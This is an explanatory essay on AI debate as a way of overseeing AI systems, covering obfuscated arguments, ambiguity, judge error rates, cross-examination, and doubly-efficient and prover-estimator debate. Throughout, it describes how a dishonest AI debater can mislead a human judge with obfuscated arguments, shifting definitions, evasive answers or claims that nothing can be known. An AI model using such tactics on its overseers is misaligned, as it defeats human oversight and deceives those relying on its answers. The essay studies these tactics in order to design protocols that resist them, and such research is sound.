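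Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for false answers to three of the physics questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, the answers below a node should together imply the answer at that node. The tree has a flaw if one of these inferences fails, or if one of the dishonest answers is obviously worse than the honest one. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except to check every node. As far as they could tell, it was possible to build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

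The trees for true answers weren't clearly different. One had around 30 nodes even though less than half of it was expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement at any leaf was over whether a step was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Another tree for a true answer, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, but the debaters had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost at one of the nodes because the supporting quotations were weak, and would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument.

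The judge had to be so confident because of the scoring rule. If a step has a 98% chance of being true and the honest debater says so, a rival who claims 99.99% will look better 98% of the time, so only naming a winner would reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano instead scored the stated probabilities with a rule that heavily penalizes being very confident and wrong. If the honest debater gives a step 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%, the honest debater comes out ahead under such a rule only if the judge thinks the step is at least 98.9% likely to be true. Even a judge that confident about each step couldn't be confident in the whole argument, because 30 independent steps that are each 99% likely to be true have only a 74% chance of all being true.

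The study was informal and didn't measure how often such arguments defeat honest debaters. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that the effect was not "robustly experimentally shown". She felt pessimistic but didn't think others should necessarily be convinced. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she said the team hadn't tested this systematically. She also thought AI systems might be better than people at making such arguments. The study shows that the problem arises outside number theory, but not how often an honest debater would win with more time or a better choice of argument.

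### Small enough to search or robust enough to survive

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if the debaters could find a flaw in it by choosing branches at random. They could find one if the tree is small enough to search, or if many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false.

The voting trees from the discussion of random errors show how much robustness helps. A tree of depth 5 with three branches at each node has 243 leaves. If the conclusion needs every leaf to be true, one false leaf makes it false, and a judge would have to check 231 leaves to have a 95% chance of finding it. If each node needs only two of its three branches to be true, the conclusion can be false only if at least 32 leaves are false. A judge who checks about 20 leaves at random and finds them all true can be about 95% sure that the conclusion isn't false.

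Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. A debate may still handle arguments too large for an unaided person, but these arguments may have to be small compared with the amount of computation used in training.

Barnes and Christiano also state this limit in terms of complexity theory. When debaters have unlimited computing power, debate covers all of PSPACE, and a later version of the rules covered an even larger class in theory. The two claim that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in *MA*, which is probably a much smaller class. MA is named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin can solve any problem but may lie, and he gives Arthur one complete written proof. Arthur has limited time, may make random choices, and must decide correctly with high probability whether the proof is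 good.

The whole argument therefore has to be short enough to write down and check. A reader suggested that the debaters each begin by writing out their full argument in language the judge understands, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported passage. Barnes agreed that this would work, and said it was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice. But the time this takes grows with the length of the argument, and the original hope was that a short debate could settle an argument far too long for anyone to write down. If the debaters can write everything out, a model trained to imitate a human checker could check it without a debate.

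The limit matters outside complexity theory because people and models can often answer correctly without being able to lay out their reasons step by step. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. The expert relies on concepts that shorten the reasoning and trusts them from long experience.

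Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could claim that the rule worked well on each half of the training data, and invite its opponent to challenge one of these two claims. But neither debater remembers how well the rule did on each example. Like Bob with his two intervals, an opponent who suspects that the rule did worse than claimed can't tell which half to attack.

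Later protocols avoid the problem, but only for some arguments. Doubly-efficient debate requires a debater to write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge. Prover-estimator debate lets the honest debater answer with probabilities instead of pointing to the flaw, but it also rejects true arguments if small errors in their parts could overturn them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says the protocol can't avoid this, because it can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* supports the idea that an argument must be either small or robust. It proves that no protocol can be better than its own at finding the flaw, up to a constant factor, if the protocol can only ask for human judgements and has no other information about how people reach them.

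### Whether a judge could recognise such an argument

The problem would mostly disappear if some feature distinguished obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano considered a few. An obfuscated argument usually isn't the debater's reason for believing anything, but an honest debater may also have to present an argument that differs from their own reasoning. If they reached the answer with an intuitive shortcut, they must either justify the shortcut to the judge or argue without it. Obfuscated arguments also tend to be long and to depend on every step, but the honest trees about physics were also long and depended on many nodes.

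It also seems reasonable to ask a debater who alleges a flaw to show it. This works if the debater could find any flaw that existed, as with the short proof for the primality test, because failing to find one is then evidence that the proof is sound. But the judge needs to know that the debater could have found it. In some cases the debater couldn't, and an honest debater who alleges a real flaw would lose for being unable to locate it. In others, the honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent could have found a flaw, or knows but can't explain why to the judge.

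*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to test this. In the factoring game, Bob could pick two secret primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, he has shown that Alice can't answer the kind of question her argument depends on. This works only if the copy can't tell the planted question from those in the real debate.

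Bob can't always make such a question. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a required output. For some puzzles built from such a function, making an example with a known solution is as hard as solving the puzzle. A reader objected that Alice's copy could just say "I don't know". The reply was that if she kept saying this about similar questions, it could count as evidence that she didn't know the answers in the real debate either. But someone would first have to show that the questions were similarly difficult, and the researchers didn't know how to define similar difficulty usefully.

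Another reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but doubted that an expert's reasons for suspicion would survive a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to break that feeling into steps a judge can check. Barnes said on AXRP that she might find an argument in mechanics fishy because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges would be in that position in any field where they need the debate.

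## What makes a question crisp, and why its absence makes errors worse

For their debates about physics, Barnes and colleagues wanted problems with "clearly one right answer" for anyone who understood them. Several problems looked suitable until the team began constructing false arguments for them and noticed that the wording allowed a reasonable case for a different answer. Such ambiguity is common outside physics textbooks. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes "fuzzy tasks that might not have one crisp, correct answer". His examples include judging which of two replies is less offensive, and whether anyone was harmed during a long series of actions by an AI agent.

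A *crisp question* is one whose answer competent people would agree on and could check, given the facts and enough time. Crisp questions can be very hard. Nobody has factored RSA-2048, but anyone with a computer could check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Some easy-sounding questions aren't crisp. For example, people can disagree about whether a man is bald even after counting every hair on his head.

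Crisp questions can also be subjective. Whether a particular traveller would rather be too hot than too cold is a matter of taste, but the traveller knows the answer and anyone else can ask. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives an example from the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. One community may think it correct to return at least half, and another may think otherwise. Researchers could find a community's answer by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return. So a question about values can be crisp if it specifies whose values count and those people agree.

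### Where the tree breaks

In the game about primes, a false total always has a false count beneath it for Bob to attack. This is because each number is either prime or not, everyone adds the same way, and "prime" means the same thing at the bottom of the tree as at the top. Questions that aren't crisp lack at least one of these properties.

| Why the question isn't crisp | Example | What goes wrong in the tree |
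|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | Does an iceberg's displacement increase when the air inside it escapes? | The claim can change its meaning between levels |
| Value judgements | Is a quieter city worth a longer commute? | Answers at the leaf differ, and more time or facts may not bring them together |
| Many pieces of evidence to weigh | Did a central bank's bond purchases help the economy? | People have no fixed rule for combining the subanswers |
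| Forecasts that nobody can check in time | Will a new metro line reduce car traffic over the next twenty years? | The leaf stays noisy, and no outcome arrives to correct the judge |
| Disagreement among informed people | Which of two research reports is better? | The verdict depends on who judges the leaf |

A forecast can concern a crisp event and still give judges nothing to check during training. People can get better at forecasting. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites the Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals did, and a short training in probability still improved forecasts a year or two later. But researchers could measure these results only because they learned how the events turned out. A judge who has to predict what traffic will be like in twenty years gets no such feedback.

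Irving and colleagues point out another problem with uncertain events, which they leave open. If a process involves chance, Alice can support a false claim about its outcome by describing a course of events in which every step is plausible but the whole is extremely unlikely. Ten steps that each have a 50% chance will all happen about once in a thousand times, yet a judge who looks at any one of them will find nothing odd. Bob can answer with an equally plausible course of events that ends differently, but a dishonest Bob can do the same when Alice has described a typical one.

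### From agreement to error

Without an answer key, researchers can't measure a judge's error rate directly, but they can measure how often two judges agree. Suppose each judge is wrong with probability e on yes-or-no questions, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e², or 1 − 2e(1 − e). If they agree on 75% of the leaves, e(1 − e) is 0.125 and e is about 14.6%. An argument with eight such leaves then fails about 72% of the time, by the formula for trees that need every leaf to be right.

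The equation has a second solution, 85.4%, because two judges who are usually wrong agree just as often as two who are usually right. We therefore need a separate reason to think the judges do better than chance.

If the errors are independent, more judges help a lot. A majority of seven would be wrong only 1.1% of the time, and the eight-leaf argument would fail less than 9% of the time. But two judges would also agree 75% of the time if half the leaves were crisp and both judges always got them right, while the other half were so unclear that each judge might as well toss a coin. Each judge would then be wrong 25% of the time, assuming the unclear leaves have a right answer. An argument with eight leaves drawn at random from this mixture would fail 90% of the time, and using seven judges instead of one would not lower that rate.

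Judges can also make the same mistake for the same reason. If two judges disagree on 25% of the leaves, one of them is wrong on each of those, so their average error rate is at least 12.5%. Leaves that both get wrong count as agreement but raise the error rate further. *TaP* (2025) found that people agreed almost 80% of the time on which of two model responses was better, while language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, 90% agreement would mean that each model was wrong only about 5% of the time. But models trained on similar text probably share many of their errors, so their error rate could be much higher.

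### How often people agree on open-ended answers

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgements on 5,651 pairs of long, AI-written research reports. The 16 experts all had at least a master's degree, and at least three of them chose which report in each pair they preferred overall. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs.

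Agreement also depended on the topic. Lv and colleagues report it as kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.503 for law and 0.348 for the arts. If both answers are equally common and errors are independent, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so these values correspond to error rates of 14.5% and 20.5%.

The experts would have agreed more often on an ordinary sample. Lv and colleagues removed the weaker reports and kept pairs of similar quality, because a model learns little from obvious comparisons. But the leaves that judges see in a debate may also be unusually hard to decide, because debaters have little reason to fight over a point that one of them is sure to lose.

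In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people asked which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, hardly better than chance. Much more specific questions produce much higher agreement. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts applying narrowly defined labels agreed 92.6% of the time. The table treats all of these as yes-or-no questions with independent errors.

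| Judgement | Agreement | Implied error rate | Chance that an argument needing eight such judgements fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly defined labels (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*) | 92.6% | 3.8% | 27% |
| Better of two long reports (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% | 17% | 78% |
| More persuasive argument (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 33% | 96% |

The formula doesn't fit *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), in which five experts ranked sets of three reports with gold, silver and bronze medals. The experts could also declare ties, so chance alone would produce less agreement than in a choice between two. They spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set but agreed only 55.0% of the time. For three similar benchmarks, Hwang and colleagues list agreement rates of 68%, 68.4% and 84%. They conclude that such rankings work best for comparing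 whole systems, where the noise in many judgements can average out. If one verdict on one leaf decides a debate, the noise in that verdict can't average out.

Clearer instructions seem to help raters agree. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations and reached a kappa of 0.52. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three raters followed a fixed protocol with four points of comparison and reached a kappa of 0.71, and all three chose the same label for 70 of 100 items. The tasks differed, so the protocol may not explain the whole gap.

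But a protocol can make a question crisper by replacing it with a different one. Two experts may agree about whether each citation in a report supports its claim, and still disagree about which report is better because one cares more about citations. Splitting the question then moves the disagreement from the leaves to the node where someone combines the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers splitting fuzzy research tasks into parts that are easier to evaluate, but concludes that it is unclear whether debate or amplification would work on such tasks.

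### Disagreements without a mistake

The error rates above assume that every question has a right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good even after reflecting with all the relevant knowledge. If two judges answer a question about surveillance differently because one puts privacy above security and the other doesn't, both may have reported their values correctly. The 14.6% in the earlier example would then be the share of people who hold the minority view, and nobody would have made an error. If people's views on the eight leaves were unrelated, only 28% of people would accept all eight majority answers.

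A tree can even reach a conclusion that most of its judges reject. Suppose a city should build a tram line only if the plan is both fair and affordable. One judge thinks it is both, another thinks it is fair but too expensive, and a third thinks it is affordable but unfair. Two of the three call it fair and two call it affordable, so a tree with a majority vote at each leaf recommends the tram. But two of the three would have said no if asked about the whole plan. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In amplification, where different people may handle different nodes, it could happen anywhere in the tree.

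Some parts of a value question can be crisp. People may disagree about whether an applicant deserves an interview, but most agree that the answer shouldn't depend on whether the name on the résumé sounds White or African American. An experiment with around 5,000 résumés found that employers' responses did depend on the name. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests testing whether a few steps of debate would reduce this bias, since researchers could check for the bias without knowing whom the employer should hire.

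### Weighing evidence along a single path

Many judgements depend on several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until they are arguing about a single consideration. This works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Irving and colleagues say it isn't clear whether it works in general.

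The combined judgement can be wrong even if every subanswer is right. Suppose Alice recommends a transit design because it is cheap and fast, and says that this outweighs the loss of a park. Bob may accept all her facts but think she has undervalued the park. No subanswer is false, so he can't win by following a branch down to a false leaf. The importance of one consideration may also depend on another. A ten-minute delay matters little if trains run all night, but a great deal if it makes people miss the last one, so the judge can't work out how much the delay matters from a debate about the delay alone.

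The rule that one flaw is enough to win also causes problems here, because a case built from ten weak clues can survive a misleading one, whereas a false step ruins a proof. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated her confidence in it. They want experiments before anyone relies on such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. They also worry that a judge may still believe a debater's moving point after the opponent has shown that the same debater's weaker point was misleading.

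Statistical questions can be crisp and still require a deep tree. In a debate about the average of a million measurements, the natural method is to halve the data at each level, as in the game about primes. This takes twenty levels, and the depth grows with the logarithm of the size of the data set. If each level has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that reverses the result, a debate with twenty levels is right about 83% of the time. At 5%, it is right only about 56% of the time. The debaters also need to compute the average of each subset and describe the subset in a way the judge understands.

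### Claims that change their meaning

Ambiguous wording can make the top answer wrong even if the judge never makes a mistake. Barnes and colleagues saw this in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't have to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater can therefore say that the iceberg is just the ice when the opponent attacks the claim about displacement, and that it includes the air when the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. Either way, a careful judge will accept the step under attack because it is true under the definition given.

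The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. In the physics debates, they had to fit a claim and its supporting points into 250 characters. Each split separates a small piece of the argument from the context that made its meaning clear, so a deeper tree offers more chances for meanings to shift. The possible readings also multiply, so ten terms with two meanings each give 1,024 readings of an argument.

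Barnes and colleagues' remedy is *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Because the copy was saved before the opponent attacked any part of the argument that followed, it can't tailor its answer to the attack. The opponent can ask several times and show the judge the most useful reply.

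If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says that the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the copies contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Even prime counting can need this kind of clarification. Suppose a debater claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range excludes 5, the claim is false. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but adding these two primes to the three primes up to 5 counts 5 twice.

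In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It also seemed to help in practice, but Barnes and colleagues list several ways it might fail. A debater might avoid committing to an answer by saying that the question is framed wrongly. If the debater later relied on the claim they had refused to confirm, the honest side could quote the refusal, but a sufficiently evasive strategy might still work. A dishonest debater might also create enough confusion to force a draw.

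Training could be unstable too, because each debater wants to be unpredictable to the opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two. Partners lose if their moves differ, but they have no secret way to agree on a move. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium.

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so experiments with people need a substitute. One is to return to the earlier round whenever an answer is surprising and replay the debate from there, which only works if both sides act in good faith. Another is to ask the same question of a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this second version, and a reader objected that a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest teammates would probably give different answers.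 Cross-examination also settles only what a debater meant. If a debater consistently says that a park matters more than a faster commute, the judge still has to decide whether that is right.

### Better answers and justified ignorance

Some questions have no clear truth value. For example, "the present King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false, because France has no king. A judge can avoid such puzzles by deciding which answer is better, though the better answer may still be bad. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge decides whether a claim with an objection to it is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. But accuracy and helpfulness can conflict, and Lv and colleagues' experts disagreed about which answer was better more than a quarter of the time.

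A debater can mislead the judge with true claims, even when the judge compares claims one at a time. Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest debaters split a problem wrongly and then make individually true claims that led to the wrong answer. Their rules therefore let debaters object to an argument's structure as well as its claims, so a debate can turn to whether the subanswers support the answer. If Alice calls a transit design cheap and mentions only construction costs, Bob can accept her figures and object that she left out maintenance.

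Whether the reasons support the conclusion is often the least crisp question in the debate. If the debaters split it further, they have to ask the same thing about the new parts. With prime numbers, a smaller range is always easier to check, but a dispute about relevance may not get easier as it gets narrower.

Irving and colleagues would also have judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge can compare with every competing advantage of Alaska. For a game that may be too long to analyse, the debaters could play a hundred moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins, he has shown that the question was answerable within that limit.

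*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that a system that recognises when people disagree can choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or ask people to deliberate further. Doing nothing is often safe, but not when a driver's brakes have failed and the driver has to steer left or right around an obstacle.

Debaters may learn to argue that nobody can ever know anything. Developers would notice if the system gave this answer so often that it became useless. They would find it harder to notice individual cases where the system claims too much or too little knowledge, because whether ignorance is justified is often not a crisp question either. A dishonest debater who expects to lose may also prefer "nobody can tell" to a true answer, which is easier to argue the vaguer the subject is.

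### Many weak reasons or one long chain

It would be a mistake to turn every question into a chain of crisp steps. A chain of ten independent steps, each 97% likely to be right, has only a 74% chance of being right throughout. Suppose instead that there are ten independent clues, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, the clues together raise the odds that the conclusion is true to about 58 to 1, or 98%. If three of the clues turn out to be worthless, the probability is still about 94%.

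Weighing clues can also work when the judge is poor. Suppose all ten clues point the right way, and a judge misreads the direction of each one 14.6% of the time. The judge will still read most of them correctly more than 99% of the time. With the same error rate on each step of a ten-step chain, the judge would get every step right only 21% of the time.

This advantage depends on the clues being independent. If all ten come from the same newspaper story, they count as one clue, and the conclusion is only 60% likely. An opponent may be able to show this with a crisp fact, such as where each clue came from. The advantage also shrinks when the evidence is closely balanced. With six clues on one side and four on the other, misreading one of the six produces a tie. A judge who can't combine weak evidence properly may also lose the benefit of the extra clues.

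*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is meant for subjective and fuzzy tasks, among others, but its guarantee covers only problems stable enough that small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion much. A vague question may meet that condition if the evidence heavily favors one side. An exact count of primes may not, because one misjudged number changes the total.

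## How sensitive a conclusion may be to its parts

Three debate protocols quantify how much a conclusion can change when the answers it depends on change slightly. Their guarantees are useful only if that amount is small.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The simplest of the three is the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Its basic version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by working through the argument himself. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model drafting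 a legal contract, where a person would have to read only a few sentences of a very long text. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a related measure, the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must read to decide it correctly.

But people often answer the same question differently, so the second version treats a human answer as the answer of a randomly chosen person. At each step that needs human judgement, Alice states the probability that this person would say yes. The debaters then randomly draw a yes or no with that probability, and the argument continues from there. Each debater supplies half of the randomness, so neither can rig the draw. If Bob thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people that question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to her stated probability.

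Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if about 75% of them find one. Their answers show whether Alice predicted people's judgments correctly, not whether the study is flawed. If most people would miss a flaw, an honest Alice has to predict that they will miss it. The theorem covers disagreement and random noise, but not mistakes that most people share, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list dealing with such mistakes as future work.

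Even an honest Alice can only estimate these probabilities. In an argument with T steps, errors as small as 1/T in each probability can add up to a large change in the result. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if no human probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times δ. K is always at most proportional to T, so the condition helps only if K is much smaller than T.

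Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a yes-or-no survey. A few misreported answers hardly affect the share of people who said yes, but a single one changes whether the number who said yes is odd or even. With 100 answers, each misreported 1% of the time, we would be right about odd or even only 57% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic when the answers are noisy.

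Under this condition, the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K², however long the argument is. The square comes from sampling, because halving the error of a poll takes four times as many people. The debaters' work is proportional to K² × T × log T. An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. The protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 100 for an argument of 10,000 steps.

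The number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the argument, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the judge has to detect differences of about a sixth of a percentage point, and the paper's formula for the sample size gives about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. The researchers also proved the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes this version, which covers the protocol's correctness but measures the debaters' work only by counting queries. Its constants differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean version's constants if in doubt.

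The larger drawback is that Alice has to write out the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their later paper that, for a piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. This loses the main advantage of a debate tree, which is that the debaters only expand the branches they disagree about.

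### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Prover-estimator debate keeps the tree and changes what Bob has to do. In the debates described so far, Bob has to pick the branch that contains the error, which he can't do if nobody can locate it. Here, Alice (the prover) picks the branch, and Bob (the estimator) only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the top question, and Bob gives a probability for each answer. Alice receives a small payment in proportion to the probability Bob gave to hers.
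2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim above. If it differs from his old one, Alice wins the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with it until the debate reaches a leaf.
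5. A person answers the question at the leaf. Alice wins or loses the difference between this answer and Bob's last probability, again depending on whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. If ρ is the sensitivity that the protocol allows at each split, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ in every round until they reach 1 at the leaf. Only the last round uses human judgement, while the earlier rounds compare Bob's answers with each other.

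A tree with a single split shows why Bob can't gain by doubting a true claim. Suppose the claim holds if two subclaims are both true, and they are. Here ρ is 2, so the stakes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If Bob honestly gives the claim 100%, Alice receives 0.25 and nothing afterwards. If he gives it 60%, her first payment falls to 0.15, but he then has to explain his doubt. He could say that each subclaim is 80% likely and that there is a 60% chance both are true. That agrees with his first estimate, but Alice then picks either subclaim, the person confirms it, and she wins 0.2. Or he could admit that both subclaims are certain, which contradicts his first estimate by 40 percentage points. Alice has already said that his estimate was too low, so she wins 0.2 at stakes of 1/2. Either way, Bob pays a total of 0.35 instead of 0.25.

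### Why a hidden error earns Alice little

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument. She splits the claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the claim is certainly false and each subclaim has a 10% chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them.

Alice has to pick a subclaim, and will probably pick a true one. Bob gave it a 90% chance of being true, so he is off by 1/10. If Alice bets that his estimate is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. She can postpone the bet by splitting the subclaim into ten further parts, with any error again hidden in one of them. But Bob then gives each part a 1% chance of being false, and is off by only 1/100. With q subclaims per split, his error is about 1/q after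 one level and 1/q² after two. Under the old rules, Alice won whenever Bob failed to find the error, but now she gains only from errors in his estimates, which are small here.

In general, Bob needs only probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the right answers on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such probabilities exist by starting with an estimate that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test built from Alice's abilities can distinguish the estimate from the truth, they adjust the estimate to pass that test. The number of adjustments is limited, so the resulting Bob needs only a limited number of calls to Alice's strategy.

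But developers can't build Bob this way, because each adjustment requires knowing the right answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. He is also suited to one particular Alice, so he has to adapt whenever she changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

### Stability

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subanswer under a node is wrong with probability at most ε. The node is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors are related.

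If a conclusion needs two subclaims to be true, and both are, ρ is 2. In the worst case, the two errors never happen together, so the conclusion is wrong with probability 2ε. If the errors were independent, the probability would be slightly lower, 2ε − ε². By the same reasoning, ρ is q if a conclusion needs q true subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the example of a claim that most published studies support a drug's effectiveness, where two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, one sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. In the worst case, a random quarter of the supporting studies fails at the same time. Each supporting study then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The conclusion's chance of being wrong is four times that of each supporting study, so ρ is 4. If each supporting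 study has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance.

For any majority vote, ρ is the number of true subclaims divided by the number that would have to change to reverse the result. If three out of three subclaims are true, two would have to change, and ρ is 1.5. If 50 out of 99 are true, one change is enough, and ρ is 50.

The vote among three judges shows how conservative this measure is. If each judge has a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, the vote has an error rate of 2.8%. If their errors always come in pairs, the vote's error rate can rise to 15%, the limit set by a ρ of 1.5. ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its parts, so stability limits how fast errors grow but does not guarantee that they shrink.

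K describes the whole argument, while ρ describes a single split, and the effect of ρ multiplies from level to level. If every split in a tree of depth d is ρ-stable, a leaf error rate of ε leads to an error of at most ρ^d × ε at the top. At depth 10 with ρ = 2, this bound is 1,024 times the leaf error rate, the same as the worst case for a tree that needs all 1,024 leaves to be right. With ρ = 4, the bound is about a million times the leaf error rate, so to guarantee an error of at most 10% at the top, judges could get only about one leaf in ten million wrong. Errors that are mostly independent can raise the error at the top far less. The theorem about prover-estimator debate doesn't cover leaf errors, because it assumes that human answers at the leaves are correct.

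This definition comes from the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the earlier preprint. It uses a single number, ρ, that must hold for errors of every size. The paper's introduction still mentions "(ε, ρ)-stability", a condition with two numbers, so summaries based on the earlier preprint may state the requirement differently.

### A guarantee that shrinks with depth

The theorem's first part, *completeness*, means that an honest Alice can win. If her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. The second part, *soundness*, means that Alice can't gain from dishonesty. For every strategy she might use, some Bob can limit her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η.

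| Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 1/3.4 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Depth 5 | 1/11 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |
| Depth 10 | 1/86 | 1/2,048 | about 1/4.2 million |

An Alice who is always right may earn only 1/2,048 per debate, so these numbers don't measure accuracy. But the reward for being right shrinks as they do. At depth 10 with ρ = 2, an Alice who answers 90% of questions correctly could earn about 1/20,000 less per debate than one who always does. With ρ = 4, the difference is about 1/42,000,000. The number of debates needed to detect such a difference is a problem for training.

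It is also a problem for Bob. The amount η is what Alice can gain from his imprecision, so it has to be smaller than the reward for honesty. Bob therefore has to be more precise in deeper trees, and precision is expensive. The theorem's bound on the size of his computation is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. If η shrinks in step with 1/ρ^(d+1), each additional level multiplies the bound by slightly more than ρ², which is 4 for ρ = 2 and 16 for ρ = 4. Going from depth 5 to depth 10 increases it about 4,000 times for ρ = 2 and about 4 million times for ρ = 4. This is only an upper limit, and a trained Bob might manage with much less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a comparable lower limit exists.

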